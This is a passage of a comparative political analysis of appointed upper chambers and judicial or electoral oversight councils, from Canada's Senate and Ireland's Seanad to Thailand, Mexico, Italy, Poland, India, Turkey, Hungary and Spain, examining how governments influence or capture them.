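Canada's governor general appoints senators on the prime minister's advice, and they serve until age 75. In 1990 most senators were Liberals whom earlier prime ministers had chosen, and they held up a new goods and services tax proposed by the Progressive Conservative prime minister, Brian Mulroney. The constitution allows four or eight extra senators with the monarch's approval, and in September Mulroney became the first prime minister to use this rule, adding eight. The tax passed in December by 55 votes to 49, but would have failed by two votes without the new senators.

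Even with the extra senators, the chamber rejected the same government's abortion bill in January 1991, on a tied vote of 43 to 43. Senators were free to vote their consciences on that bill, whereas they had divided by party on the tax.

In 2016 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced an independent advisory board that recommends candidates for the Senate, though the prime minister still makes the choice. Senator Peter Harder, one of the first to join under the new process, described its first decade in the Senate of Canada's *Debates of the Senate (Hansard)* (2026). His group had joined a chamber of 42 Conservatives, 26 Liberals and 14 senators without a party. Only 17 of those senators were still serving by then. Another 93 appointments followed his group's over the next three parliaments. Harder called the Senate less partisan and more independent, but as an early appointee and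 former government representative in the chamber, he is hardly neutral.

A Senate without party discipline can still defer to the government. In June 2025 Canada's Senate passed a bill to speed up large infrastructure projects six days after the Commons did. It made no amendments and debated the bill for only two days, with some senators citing trust in the government, according to The Hill Times' *Senate passes Carney’s controversial nation-building bill, citing ‘trust’ in the government*. The Senate's record of votes shows one attempt to amend the bill failed by 58 votes to 15, with ten abstentions.

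The following March the Senate did amend a government bill that would give ministers sweeping powers over immigration (CIC News, *Major immigration bill amended by Senate*, 2026). Such amendments go back to the Commons, which can refuse them. In 2016, senators tried to widen access to assisted dying but gave way when the Commons rejected their main change. During its first decade the reformed Senate faced only Liberal governments, and Liberal prime ministers had appointed most of its members. A government of another party would be a better test of its independence. If the Senate then became much more obstructive, its earlier restraint would look like partisanship.

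### Ireland's Seanad

According to Russell, Ireland's Seanad is the only chamber that combines directly elected, indirectly elected and appointed members, with no hereditary ones. University graduates elect six of its 60 members. Politicians, mostly local councillors, elect 43 from panels that represent fields such as agriculture and labour. The taoiseach (prime minister) appoints the other 11 after each general election.

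Those eleven senators usually determine who controls the chamber. If the taoiseach chooses eleven loyal supporters, the government needs only 20 of the 49 elected members for a majority, or about 41%. It generally gets them, because councillors and members of parliament tend to elect people from their own parties. The Seanad can delay most bills for only 90 days. But the constitution allows a majority of senators, together with a third of the lower house, to ask the president to hold back a bill of national importance until the voters have had a say. Nobody has ever used this provision, and a government with a Seanad majority can prevent its use.

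The Irish government's advantage in the Seanad depends on timing. In December 1994 a new coalition took office without an election and had to work with the eleven senators its predecessor had named. It governed until 1997 without a Seanad majority. This would happen more often if a rule put the nominations on a different calendar from the government's.

Ireland's Seanad has occasionally voted against the government. In 1959 it rejected, by one vote, a Fianna Fáil government's plan to replace proportional representation with a system that would have helped the party. The lower house overrode the Seanad, but the change needed a referendum, and voters rejected it. In October 2013 another government proposed abolishing the Seanad, and 51.7% of voters opposed the change. Some of those who campaigned to keep the Seanad wanted to reform it, so the result doesn't show that voters approved of how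 it worked.

### Chambers that voted to abolish themselves

In the Australian state of Queensland, the governor appointed members of the upper house, the Legislative Council, for life on the government's advice. After Labor won the 1915 election, the Council blocked many of its bills. In a 1917 referendum, about three in five voters chose to keep the Council. The governor also refused to add enough Labor members to change its majority.

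His departure removed that obstacle. In 1920 William Lennon, a former Labor politician acting in the governor's place, appointed 14 new members. The enlarged Council voted to abolish itself in October 1921 and ceased to exist in March 1922. Life tenure protected the existing members from dismissal but did not stop the government from outnumbering them.

New Zealand also abolished its upper chamber, the Legislative Council, in 1950. The Council had long been weak, partly because members had served seven-year terms since 1891 and needed the government to reappoint them. Sidney Holland's National Party, which had promised abolition, won the 1949 election and appointed about 25 new members who had agreed to vote to abolish the chamber. Journalists called them the "suicide squad", a name already used in Queensland. By then the Council had seldom resisted governments, so its abolition removed a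 weaker check than Queensland's had.

### Do unelected members have the standing to resist?

The main objection to relying on such chambers is that appointed members lack the standing to defy an elected government and will give way whenever it insists, because they know the public won't defend them. Attlee's years in office support this objection, as does the habit of backing down that Russell describes. Brake expects the same if Reform UK, a right-wing party with little or no representation in the Lords, forms a government. He thinks peers aware of their own illegitimacy would hesitate to oppose it, especially if it threatened to appoint 200 peers of its own.

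Defenders reply that a chamber that only revises and delays bills needs less of an electoral mandate than one with a veto. Canada's Supreme Court went further and treated the lack of a mandate as useful. It reasoned that appointed senators would confine themselves to reviewing legislation and would not act as equals of the Commons, according to a passage quoted by The Progressives, a Canadian political site. Forsyth makes a similar case for the Lords, which he says asks MPs to think again and leaves the decision to them. He worries that elected members would feel entitled to block bills outright.

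A rough comparison of Ireland and Britain suggests that an upper chamber's mandate is not decisive in how often it resists the government. The Seanad has a better claim to a mandate than the House of Lords, since 49 of its 60 members win some kind of election, while the public elects no member of the Lords. Yet the Seanad, which also has a shorter power of delay, resists far less often. The likeliest explanation is that the taoiseach's eleven nominees usually complete a government majority in the Seanad, while no British government has had a majority in the Lords since 1999. The chambers also differ in other ways, including their size and the time they spend on detailed scrutiny.

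Public support also doesn't protect an upper house much unless the law gives it effect. Voters in both Queensland and Ireland decided to keep their upper houses. Ireland's constitution required voters' consent to abolition, so the Seanad survived. Queensland's government appointed new members and abolished its upper house anyway.

The defenders' reply holds only if the chamber delays bills without blocking them. In 2025 the House of Commons approved a bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales, on which the government was neutral. Peers then proposed more than 1,200 amendments, over 800 of them tabled or sponsored by seven members, and the bill ran out of time in April 2026. Because the Lords sets no time limits on debate, a small group could in effect veto the bill for that session. According to LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying*, more than 100 peers later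 wrote to MPs that the filibuster had undermined trust in the chamber. Opponents of the bill could answer that a law about ending lives deserves unusually close examination. But an unelected chamber that uses procedure to block a bill invites challenges to its right to decide, which it mostly avoids when it only revises legislation.

The reply doesn't extend to chambers with much larger powers, such as Thailand's Senate, whose military-appointed members once helped choose the prime minister.

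### What the influential chambers had in common

In the cases where an upper chamber changed or stopped a government's policy, the government lacked a dependable majority there. Governments had no such majority in the Lords after 1999, in Canada's Senate before the eight extra appointments and again on the abortion bill, or in Queensland's Council until 1920. They almost always had one in the Seanad. Napoleon's Senate turned against him only when he could no longer reward or punish its members.

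Secure tenure helped, mainly because it let appointees of several past governments accumulate. It was not enough by itself, since Napoleon's senators and Queensland's councillors both sat for life. The House of Lords has also depended on support in the elected chamber, and its defeats of the government tend to last when some of the government's own MPs agree with them.

The last condition is a limit on new seats. Mulroney could add only eight senators, enough to overcome a narrow majority but not a larger one. Asquith needed the king's consent to create peers, and Queensland's government had to wait for a governor more willing to appoint members. Britain's safeguard today is mostly the size of the House of Lords. Forsyth's figures imply about 800 members in July 2026, so 200 new Reform UK peers would make up only a fifth of the enlarged chamber and would need allies to win votes. But no law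 would stop a prime minister from appointing several hundred more.

Lord Burns, who led a 2017 review of the size of the House of Lords, still wants a limit on numbers, 15-year terms for new members, and party appointments that reflect recent election results. He said in October 2026 that successive prime ministers had shown little interest, Llewelyn reports in *Labour must honour its manifesto and replace House of Lords*. Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, supports replacing the Lords with a senate of the nations and regions, but Brake cites reports that he will leave major reform until after the next election. A government that wanted to pack the chamber could therefore take office before any limit exists.

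## Does electing some of the members make a council more independent?

Reformers often propose electing some of a council's members to make it more independent of those who appoint the rest. The result depends on who votes. Thailand and Mexico have let the general public vote, Italy lets judges elect most of the council that oversees them, and in many countries parliament chooses some of the members. Thailand has also tried limiting the vote to the candidates themselves.

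### Thailand's four Senates

Since 1997, Thailand has filled its Senate in four different ways. Under all four, senators have helped decide who sits on the Constitutional Court, the Election Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The court can ban political parties, as Prachatai English notes, which makes these seats politically valuable.

| Senate | Members | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
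| 2000–06 | 200 | Voters |
| 2008–14 | 150 | Voters for 76, a committee for 74 |
| 2019–24 | 250 | The military government |
| Since 2024 | 200 | The candidates themselves, in occupational groups |

This is only a rough experiment, because two coups and several changes to the Senate's other powers came in between.

Under Thailand's 1997 constitution, voters elected senators, who could not belong to a party. But many were relatives or allies of party politicians, and opponents of Thaksin Shinawatra, prime minister from 2001, accused him of using friendly senators to fill seats on the watchdog bodies. In February 2006, 28 senators asked the Constitutional Court to examine his business dealings, but the court refused. Nelson (2006), in *Political Turmoil in Thailand*, expected the Senate election in April 2006 to give Thaksin's party control of the chamber. The army overthrew Thaksin that September.

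Criticism of the 2000 and 2006 elections influenced the drafters of the 2007 constitution, according to *Constitutional contestation over Thailand*. They let voters choose one senator per province and had a seven-member committee select the rest. Most of the committee's members led watchdog bodies that the Senate helped to fill, so these bodies and half of the Senate were in effect choosing each other. The chief of the Constitutional Court, whom the military had installed, headed the committee in 2008. Dawn's *Thais vote for Senate* reported that analysts saw the appointed seats as a way for generals and royalists to restrain a lower house dominated by Thaksin's allies.

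Senators took two prime ministers from Thaksin's camp to the Constitutional Court. The court removed Samak Sundaravej in 2008 for accepting payment to host a television cooking show, and Thaksin's sister Yingluck in May 2014 over the transfer of an official. It had earlier blocked her party's attempt to make the whole Senate elected again.

The army took power again that month and later appointed all 250 members of the next Senate. More than 40% of them had military or police backgrounds, Chambers (2021) noted. For five years the senators joined the elected lower house in voting on the choice of prime minister. In 2019 every senator except the chamber's president, who abstained, voted for the coup leader, Prayut Chan-o-cha. Pita Limjaroenrat's Move Forward Party won the most seats in the 2023 election, but only 13 senators supported him, and he never became prime minister. Srettha Thavisin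 took the post instead. As the senators' term ended in May 2024, forty of them asked the Constitutional Court to remove Srettha for giving a cabinet post to a man with a criminal conviction. The court removed him in August, as *How the Constitutional Court Erodes Electoral Integrity in Thailand* recounts.

### An electorate of candidates

The method Thailand used to choose senators in 2024 was meant to keep parties out. According to *Bhumjaithai Party Reaps Windfall Benefits from Astonishing Outcome of Thai Senate Election* (Chalermpalanupap, 2024), the chief drafter of the constitution had wanted people from different walks of life instead of politicians. Candidates had to be at least 40, with ten years' experience in one of 20 occupational groups, and only candidates could vote. About 48,200 people each paid a fee of 2,500 baht (US$70) to stand. Votes in districts and then provinces cut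 the field to about 3,000, who chose ten senators from each group.

But such a small electorate is cheap to organise. Candidates could prove their occupation with a letter from someone else in the same group, so an organiser could pay supporters to stand and vote for somebody else. The fees for 5,000 such candidates would have totalled about $350,000. Lists of recommended names circulated, and many candidates did not vote for themselves. Thai commentators estimated that as many as 120 of the 200 winners were close to Bhumjaithai, a conservative party with only 71 of the 500 seats in the lower house. Its leader, Anutin Charnvirakul, denied any involvement.

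Lohatepanont (2024), in *The new Thai Senate*, expected the chamber to be less powerful and less predictable than the military-appointed one before it. The new Senate could no longer vote on the prime minister, but its members could still petition the Constitutional Court. In 2025, 36 senators petitioned against the prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, over a leaked phone call with Cambodia's former leader. The court removed her in August, and the lower house chose Anutin to succeed her.

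In all four versions, a minority of senators could bring a prime minister before the court. The petition against Thaksin failed, while those against four later prime ministers succeeded. The legal questions differed, but the record suggests the choice of judges mattered at least as much as the choice of senators.

The current Senate strongly influences that choice. Chalermpalanupap calculated that retirements would let it fill seven of the court's nine seats in its first three years. A nominee needs the support of a majority of senators, and in March 2025 they rejected two candidates whom a selection committee had approved. The president of the Supreme Court led that committee, and the leader of the opposition was a member, according to the Bangkok Post's *Nominees feel the blues*. The committee's broad membership had little effect on the result because one bloc controlled the final vote.

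### The collusion cases

The Election Commission received the complaints about the 2024 Senate selection, and by August 2026 the Senate had chosen four of the commission's seven members (Lohatepanont, 2026, *Where We Stand on the Senate Collusion Case*). In 2025, a joint panel of the commission and the justice ministry's investigators recommended action against 229 people, including 138 sitting senators. In March 2026, a subcommittee of the commission reportedly voted 5–2 to clear all 229. The two dissenters thought that 134 of the senators had a case to answer, according to The Nation's *ECT subcommittee says 229 in Senate collusion case have no case* (2026).

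On 14 September, the full commission voted to refer 77 people to the Supreme Court, including 26 sitting senators but no member of parliament or party executive. The commission's chairman said that the evidence against the politicians was not credible enough and that their finances showed nothing irregular, according to The Thaiger's *Election Commission refers 77 people in Senate election probe*.

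That vote was also 5–2. The military's Senate had appointed both dissenters, and the current Senate had appointed four of the five commissioners in the majority (Lohatepanont, 2026, *Bhumjaithai Avoids Court in Senate Collusion Case*). This is weak evidence of loyalty to appointers, because two commissioners picked at random from the seven would both be among the three appointed by the military's Senate one time in seven.

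The main case had not reached the Supreme Court by early December. The deadline for filing it is 12 January 2027, and one commissioner has denied stalling, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics. The separate criminal investigation into alleged money laundering had reportedly stalled by June (Thai Examiner, *Election Commission to decide finally on 2024 Senate allegations*, 2026).

The Supreme Court agreed to hear three cases from losing candidates who dispute some winners' qualifications. The commission voted 5–2 to ask the Constitutional Court to declare the commission's decisions on such questions final. The minority objected that the petition interfered with the Supreme Court's power of review, as The Thaiger reported. On 25 November the Constitutional Court unanimously refused the petition because it had no power to rule on the Supreme Court's jurisdiction (The Thaiger's *ด่วน!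 ศาลรัฐธรรมนูญ ไม่รับคำร้อง กกต. ปมอำนาจศาลฎีกาตรวจสอบคุณสมบัติ สว* (2026)).

In January the court had also cleared two former ministers whom senators accused of abusing their authority over the investigation (Thai Examiner, *Former ministers cleared over roles in Department of Special Investigation*, 2026). A court that simply obeyed the Senate's majority would be unlikely to issue either ruling, though the November one rested on a narrow point of jurisdiction.

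### Mexico's judicial elections

Voters in Thailand's first Senate elections had to choose among candidates without party labels. Mexican voters faced a harder version of this task on 1 June 2025, when they elected all nine members of the Supreme Court, about half of the other federal judges, and many local judges. The previous president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, had pushed through the switch to elected judges in 2024. He and his supporters argued that the old judiciary was corrupt, full of judges' relatives and answerable to nobody.

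Each of the three branches of government could nominate candidates. That resembles mixed appointment, but López Obrador's party, Morena, controlled both the presidency and Congress. The judiciary's screening committee stopped work during a legal dispute over the reform, and the Senate completed the committee's list. Parties could not campaign, and candidates could spend only their own money. The Supreme Court ballot alone listed 64 names.

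Only about 13% of Mexico's electorate turned out. At that turnout, a group that can mobilise 7% of the electorate has a majority, and it can win with less if the other votes are scattered. Before the vote, people across the country received folded paper guides, nicknamed *acordeones* (accordions), listing the numbers of the candidates to choose. All nine winners of Supreme Court seats appeared on widely circulated guides. Three of them were sitting justices whom López Obrador had nominated, and a fourth had been his legal adviser. Morena denied organising the guides. The federal electoral tribunal rejected a proposal to annul the Supreme Court election by three votes to two.

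With so many unfamiliar names, nine matches out of nine would be remarkable if a guide had no effect. But the matches do not prove that the guides decided the result, since a guide could have listed candidates who were already likely to win.

Voters also elected the five members of a new Judicial Discipline Tribunal, which can dismiss federal judges and whose decisions cannot be appealed. The winners included Celia Maya, a former Morena candidate for state governor, and Bernardo Bátiz, who was Mexico City's attorney general when López Obrador was mayor. The tribunal may prove more important for judges' independence than the elections themselves, because even a judge in a small district who may never meet a party organiser knows that the tribunal will read any complaint about an unpopular ruling. Its decisions will show whether it punishes judges for ruling against the government.

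### Italy's judges and their factions

Judges know much more about each other than voters know about judges, so an election within the profession ought to avoid the problems seen in Mexico. In Italy, judges and prosecutors belong to one profession, and the constitution gives them two-thirds of the elected seats on the High Council of the Judiciary. Parliament elects the other third from law professors and experienced lawyers. Since a 2022 reform, the profession has had 20 of these seats and parliament's choices have had ten. The president of the republic chairs the council, and the heads of the top court and its prosecution office also have seats. The council decides on appointments, transfers, promotions and discipline.

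This arrangement limits the government's influence, but the profession has organised itself into factions called *correnti* (currents). They began as groups with different ideas about law and the judge's role, and they range from left to right. They run candidates for the council, and critics say that those who win look after the careers of fellow members, which gives a judge who wants to lead a court a reason to join.

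In 2019 police were investigating Luca Palamara, a prosecutor and former president of the judges' association, for corruption, and had turned his phone into a listening device. That May it recorded a late-night meeting at a Rome hotel, where Palamara, several council members and two politicians discussed who should become Rome's next chief prosecutor. One of the politicians, Luca Lotti, was facing a case brought by that office. Five council members elected by the profession resigned, and the council later expelled Palamara from the judiciary.

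So election by the profession had not kept politicians out. The factions had given politicians a few people to bargain with who could deliver other members' votes. Prosecutors in another city exposed the affair, and neither the politicians nor the factions had managed to stop them. The 2022 reform changed the voting system partly to weaken the factions, but they still won almost all of the profession's seats that year.

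### Choosing members by lot

Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government proposed to end the factions' control by replacing the election with a lottery. Its constitutional reform would have separated judges and prosecutors into two professions, each with its own council. Two-thirds of each council's members would have been chosen by lot from all the judges or prosecutors, and one-third by lot from a list of lawyers and professors drawn up by parliament. A new court, also chosen partly by lot, would have taken over discipline. Parliament approved the plan in October 2025, but without the two-thirds majority needed to avoid a referendum. Voters rejected it in March 2026 by roughly 54% to 46%. Because they had to accept or reject the whole package, the result doesn't clearly show what they thought of selection by lot.

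The case for a lottery is that nobody can promise a seat or demand anything in return for one. A lottery also removes the advantage that an organised faction has in an election. If 30% of judges belong to one faction and the others split their votes among many candidates, the faction could win every seat in a simple election. If a lottery fills 20 seats, the faction gets six on average and has about a 1.7% chance of getting more than half, by the same formula used earlier for loyal appointers. The risk is greater on a smaller council, rising to about 10% with nine seats. If most of the profession leans one way, a lottery will usually reproduce that majority.

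Opponents of choosing members by lot object that a judge who is good at deciding cases may know little about running courts or comparing hundreds of careers. Supporters reply that a state which trusts any judge to send people to prison can trust the same judge to assess a colleague. This argument is stronger for discipline, which resembles ordinary judging, than for appointments and budgets. Inexperienced members would also depend more on the council's staff and on colleagues who know the procedures, the kind of dependence on information that Garoupa and Ginsburg describe. Factions could still recruit members after the draw.

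Screening candidates first would deal with some of this, but it gives power to the screeners. Mexico also used a lottery to shorten the lists of candidates its committees had already approved, but this did little to weaken Morena's influence.

Members chosen by lot also have less authority in a dispute with a minister, because they cannot claim, as elected members can, to speak for thousands of colleagues. Critics of the Italian plan saw an imbalance between its two lotteries. The judges would have been a random group of strangers, while parliament's majority could have filled a short list with people it trusted, so that any draw would suit it. On a council with today's numbers, ten such members voting together would need only six of the 20 judges for a majority of the 30. A fairer version would draw both groups from equally wide pools, or require a large parliamentary majority for the list.

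### Which electorate for which council?

Members elected by parliament have open ties to parties. Italy requires a three-fifths majority for parliament's ten seats, and the parties usually divide them among themselves. These members can't control the council alone, but they can find allies. The vice-president runs the council day to day, and in January 2023 the council gave the post to a lawyer proposed by the governing League party. He won by 17 votes to 14, so at least seven of his votes must have come from members parliament hadn't elected. If parliament had also elected the judges' seats, the governing parties would have had little need to persuade anyone. That is why Poland's decision to let parliament elect the judicial members mattered so much.

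Public election makes members depend on whoever can tell voters which names to choose. In a country with a dominant party, this is likely to be the party in power, which an oversight council most needs to resist. Banning party labels increases this dependence, because voters lose their main source of information while the party keeps its organisers. Public election is safer for a few prominent seats, where voters can get to know the candidates, than for hundreds of technical posts. Thailand's system, in which the candidates themselves were the voters, had two disadvantages, since the voters were few enough to organise easily and did not answer to the public.

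Election by the profession protects a council best from ministers but worst from the profession itself, so it suits a council that shields judges from the government better than one that disciplines them. Industry-elected seats on a body that sets standards for AI companies would raise the same problem. Italy's council uses the same members to shield judges and to discipline them. If elected professionals handled appointments and a separate body, drawn mostly from outside the profession, handled discipline, judges would no longer choose the people who punish them. But Mexico also separated discipline, and its tribunal shows how much then depends on who fills the disciplinary body.

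## How have governments taken over councils meant to be out of their reach?

A government can dismiss council members it dislikes, as US presidents have done with commissioners, but other governments have used quieter methods. Poland changed who elects the members, India replaced one of the people who select them, Turkey enlarged its council, and Hungary moved its council's powers to a new office. In Spain, a party that liked the sitting members refused to agree on successors.

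### Poland: new voters for the same seats

Poland's National Council of the Judiciary proposes new judges to the president. It has 25 members, and the constitution reserves 15 seats for judges, who serve four-year terms on the council, but doesn't specify who elects them. Until 2017, other judges elected them.

The Law and Justice party (PiS), in government since 2015, used that gap. In July 2017 its majority passed a bill that moved the election to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, vetoed it after large street protests and proposed his own version. The law he signed in December required three-fifths of the votes in the first round, but only an absolute majority in a second round if no list reached that threshold. It also ended the sitting judges' terms early. In March 2018 the Sejm elected 15 new ones while most of the opposition boycotted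 the vote. After that vote, parliament and the executive had filled 23 of the 25 seats.

In November 2019 the EU's Court of Justice told Polish courts to assess the new council by considering the early end of the old members' terms, the Sejm's choice of their successors and the way the council then did its work. The court said each of these might be acceptable alone, but together they could cast doubt on the council's independence. Poland's Supreme Court ruled the next month that the council was not independent. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, held that Poland had violated the rights of Jan Grzęda, one of the judges whose council term the law cut short, because he could not challenge this in court.

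Those rulings had limited effect in Poland. The government replaced a disciplinary chamber of the Supreme Court in 2022 after the EU court found it insufficiently independent. But many of the new chamber's judges also owed their appointments to the restructured council (Harper, 2026, *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists*). The council continued to nominate judges until 2026.

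PiS lost power in 2023. Donald Tusk's new government passed a bill in 2024 to give the vote back to judges, but instead of signing it, Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal, whose members PiS had chosen. The coalition then waited for the council members' terms to run out in May 2026 and filled the seats under PiS's law, but took 13 of the 15 candidates on its list from those backed by assemblies of judges. According to Dziennik.pl's *Sejm wybrał nowych członków KRS*, the law also required the list to include at least one candidate from each parliamentary group. The other two seats therefore went to PiS's candidate, the former deputy justice minister Łukasz Piebiak, and to a judge proposed by the far-right Confederation.

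The list won by 235 votes to 18, with five abstentions. PiS boycotted the vote, citing an order from the Constitutional Tribunal to suspend the election. If 134 of the 202 absent deputies had come and voted against the list, it would have fallen short of the three-fifths needed in the first round. It would still have passed in the second round, under the rule PiS had written for its own use.

Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026) reported that the council adopted 143 resolutions in its first 100 days. The president's representative on the council told the same newspaper that someone might still have to rule on whether part of it had been validly chosen. The statute has not changed, so a future majority could stop consulting judges and again elect whomever it likes.

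### India: one seat on a panel of three

India's Election Commission runs national and state elections. For decades the government of the day in effect chose its members, because parliament never passed the law on appointments that the constitution provided for. In March 2023 five Supreme Court judges ruled that, until parliament passed one, a panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice would choose commissioners. One recent appointment had "mystified" the judges, according to The Indian Express' *Election Commission like 'guardian of democracy'*. The post had been empty for six months before the government completed the whole procedure for filling it in a day.

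That December, Parliament passed an act that kept the panel of three but replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister picks. Under the court's version, the prime minister would have had to persuade either his main rival or a judge. Now he and the minister hold two of the three votes. The court's panel never chose anyone, because no seat fell vacant before the act passed.

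The opposition leader can therefore object to an appointment but cannot block it. In February 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi, his home minister Amit Shah and the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi met to choose the chief election commissioner. Gandhi asked the other two to wait until the Supreme Court had ruled on the act, but they appointed Gyanesh Kumar.

The challengers have a stronger case if they can show that the act itself breaches the constitution than if they rely on the simpler argument that it contradicts the 2023 judgment. At a hearing in May 2026, two Supreme Court judges observed that the judgment was only meant to fill a vacuum until parliament acted (Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court examines validity of excluding CJI from Election Commission selection panel*). On 23 September the two judges disagreed about whether five judges should hear the case. Justice Satish Chandra Sharma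 thought it needed a larger bench, while Justice Dipankar Datta wanted to keep it. Datta's provisional view was that the act did not ensure independent selection, and he called it "far-fetched" to expect a cabinet minister to disagree with the government's leader (Singh, *'No independent counterweight'*).

They passed the question to the chief justice, who must now decide which judges will consider whether parliament could remove the chief justice from the panel. The government is still making appointments under the act nearly three years after it passed.

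### Turkey: a larger council, then a smaller one

Before 2010, Turkey's High Council of Judges and Prosecutors had seven members. The justice minister and the ministry's top official sat on it by right, and the president appointed five senior judges from nominees of the two highest courts. The council chose the judges of those courts. The governing AK Party called this a closed circle and won a referendum in September 2010 to make the council much larger.

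| Who fills the seats | Before 2010 | 2010–2017 | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice minister and deputy, by right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| President | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The two highest courts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Justice academy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other judges and prosecutors, by election | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Parliament | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 22 | 13 |

In the first election to the 2010 council, candidates whom the ministry favoured won all ten of the new seats, although the council looks good by the standards of mixed appointment. No appointer had a majority, and ordinary judges and prosecutors elected the largest group of members. But the council kept its predecessor's wide powers over judges' careers, which governments had used politically before. The Venice Commission wrote in 2010 that the core issue was whether the reform would change how the council used these powers.

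Many of the winners sympathised with the Gülen movement, a religious network then allied with the government. The alliance broke down, and in December 2013 prosecutors opened corruption cases against people close to ministers. Two months later, parliament gave the justice minister more control over the council's internal work and removed its senior staff. The Constitutional Court struck down much of this law in April 2014, but the ruling was not retroactive, so the removed officials did not get their posts back. That October, a government-backed slate won most of the ten elected seats.

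After Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, the judicial council dismissed thousands of judges and prosecutors. In April 2017, voters narrowly approved a smaller council in a second referendum, with no members elected by fellow judges and prosecutors. The president now appoints six of its 13 members, including the minister and deputy minister who sit by right, so he needs only one ally among the seven members parliament elects to have a majority. Because presidential and parliamentary elections are held together, the Venice Commission thought it very likely in 2017 that the president would influence parliament's choices through his party.

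Parliament needs a two-thirds majority to choose a candidate. If that fails, the threshold drops to three-fifths, and if that fails too, lots are drawn between the two leading candidates. Like the default rule described earlier, a draw between each side's candidate can encourage both sides to compromise. But if the opposition is divided, a majority can split its votes between two candidates of its own. With 58% of the seats, it could give each of them 29%, enough to beat opposition parties with 25% and 17%. Both candidates in the draw would then be the majority's.

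The Commission returned to the subject in its *Opinion on the composition of the Council of Judges and Prosecutors* (2024). According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's top judicial board is under 'complete' executive control*, the opinion concluded that presidential and parliamentary appointments give the executive "complete control" over the council. The Center is an advocacy group critical of the government, but the way the seats are divided supports that reading as long as the president's party and its allies control parliament.

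### Hungary: a stronger office beside the council

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. At the time, a council made up mostly of judges ran the courts. In January 2012, most of its powers passed to a new National Office for the Judiciary, whose president could appoint court leaders and intervene in the selection of judges. Parliament elects the president by a two-thirds vote for a nine-year term. The first president, Tünde Handó, was married to a founding member of Fidesz. A new National Judicial Council, with nearly all its members still elected by judges, was supposed to supervise the office but had no budget of its own.

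The council had little power to stop anything, so the government did not need to influence its members. In 2019 the council asked parliament to remove Handó for exceeding her powers, and the majority refused. The next year the council voted 13–1 against András Varga Zs. as president of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court. Parliament elected him anyway, also for nine years. Portfolio's *Szuperparlamentarizmus vagy jövőbeli aknamező?* (2026) describes how long terms and two-thirds rules, which normally protect independence, can entrench one party's choices, because a party that filled the posts alone may still be able to block their successors after it goes into opposition.

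In 2023, while the EU was withholding billions of euros from Hungary, parliament gave the council its own budget and a binding say over some of the office's decisions, but the people Fidesz had chosen stayed in their posts. The European Commission released about €10 billion that December.

In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, also more than two-thirds. On election night Magyar promised to remove Varga Zs., whose term runs until 2030. In July parliament amended the constitution so that the council can ask for the recall of the Kúria's president or the head of the judicial office, which two-thirds of parliament must then approve. If the council does nothing, judges will be able to start the process themselves, but the government had not yet written the detailed rules (Népszava's *Még nincs kész terv Varga Zs. András visszahívására*).

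Several judges objected that politicians were handing them a political decision. One told the newspaper HVG that judges who helped remove a leader the government wanted gone would engage in forbidden political activity. Others feared reprisals if a recall failed. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, also argued that repairing the rule of law was the elected majority's job, according to Mandiner's *Megy a fejvakarás a Tisza-kormányban* (2026).

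Some council members acted without waiting for the new procedure. On 2 December the council found that Varga Zs. had broken the law by appointing two presiding judges without an open competition. Six of its 14 members, signing as individual judges, asked Hungary's president, who for now is the only person able to start his removal, to consider doing so. Both appointees resigned the next day. A third judge had given up a similar post in November, a day after getting it, following objections from colleagues in the Kúria's criminal division (444, *Már tanácselnökké kinevezése másnapján lemondott Varga Zs. András egyik bizalmasa a Kúrián*, 2026). The Kúria accused the council members of exceeding their powers (Mohos, *A Kúria visszavágott a Varga Zs. András elnököt elmozdítani vágyó bíróknak*, 2026).

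The resignations are evidence that a council can have some effect without the power to dismiss anyone. But they came after the party that had chosen Varga Zs. lost power, and fewer than half of the members signed the request.

### Spain: five years without a new council

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary has a president and 20 other members, 12 of them judges. Each chamber of parliament elects ten members by a three-fifths majority, so the two largest parties have to agree. The members whose terms expired in December 2018 had taken office in 2013, when the conservative Popular Party governed with an absolute majority, and most of them were conservatives. By 2018 the Socialists were in government, and the Popular Party could keep the council's conservative majority in place by not agreeing to new members.

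The parties nearly agreed in November 2018, but the deal fell apart after the press published a message in which a Popular Party senator boasted that his party would control the Supreme Court's criminal chamber "from behind". The party later insisted on letting judges elect the 12 judicial members before any renewal. The Socialists accused it of holding the council hostage.

In Spain, delay in renewing the council mainly benefited the opposition. In 2020 the coalition government tried to end the delay by proposing to let an absolute majority in parliament elect the judicial members, much as Poland had done, but it dropped the bill after European criticism. In 2021 it barred the expired council from making senior appointments. The opposition Popular Party then had much less to gain from keeping the old council, but it still refused to agree to a new one. By 2024 roughly a third of the Supreme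 Court's seats were empty, and people waited longer for judgments.

The parties finally reached a pact in Brussels in June 2024, mediated by the European Commission, and divided the 20 seats equally. The law that followed also required the new council to propose a better way of electing its judicial members. The council could not reach a three-fifths majority for any one plan, so in February 2025 it sent parliament two, one that had judges elect these members and one that left the final choice to parliament (El Español's *El PP lleva al Congreso su 'plan de regeneración'* (2026)). Congress rejected a Popular Party bill for election by judges on 10 September 2026.

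The renewed council does not vote purely on party lines. *El reparto de Perelló con cuatro mujeres en la Comisión Permanente* (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026) reports that the council's president, Isabel Perelló, won a vote on committee seats by 12 to 9 in October 2026, with the support of the ten conservatives and one member proposed by the left-wing party Sumar. But all ten conservatives voted together, and six Supreme Court posts were still vacant.

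### Did the governments have a case?

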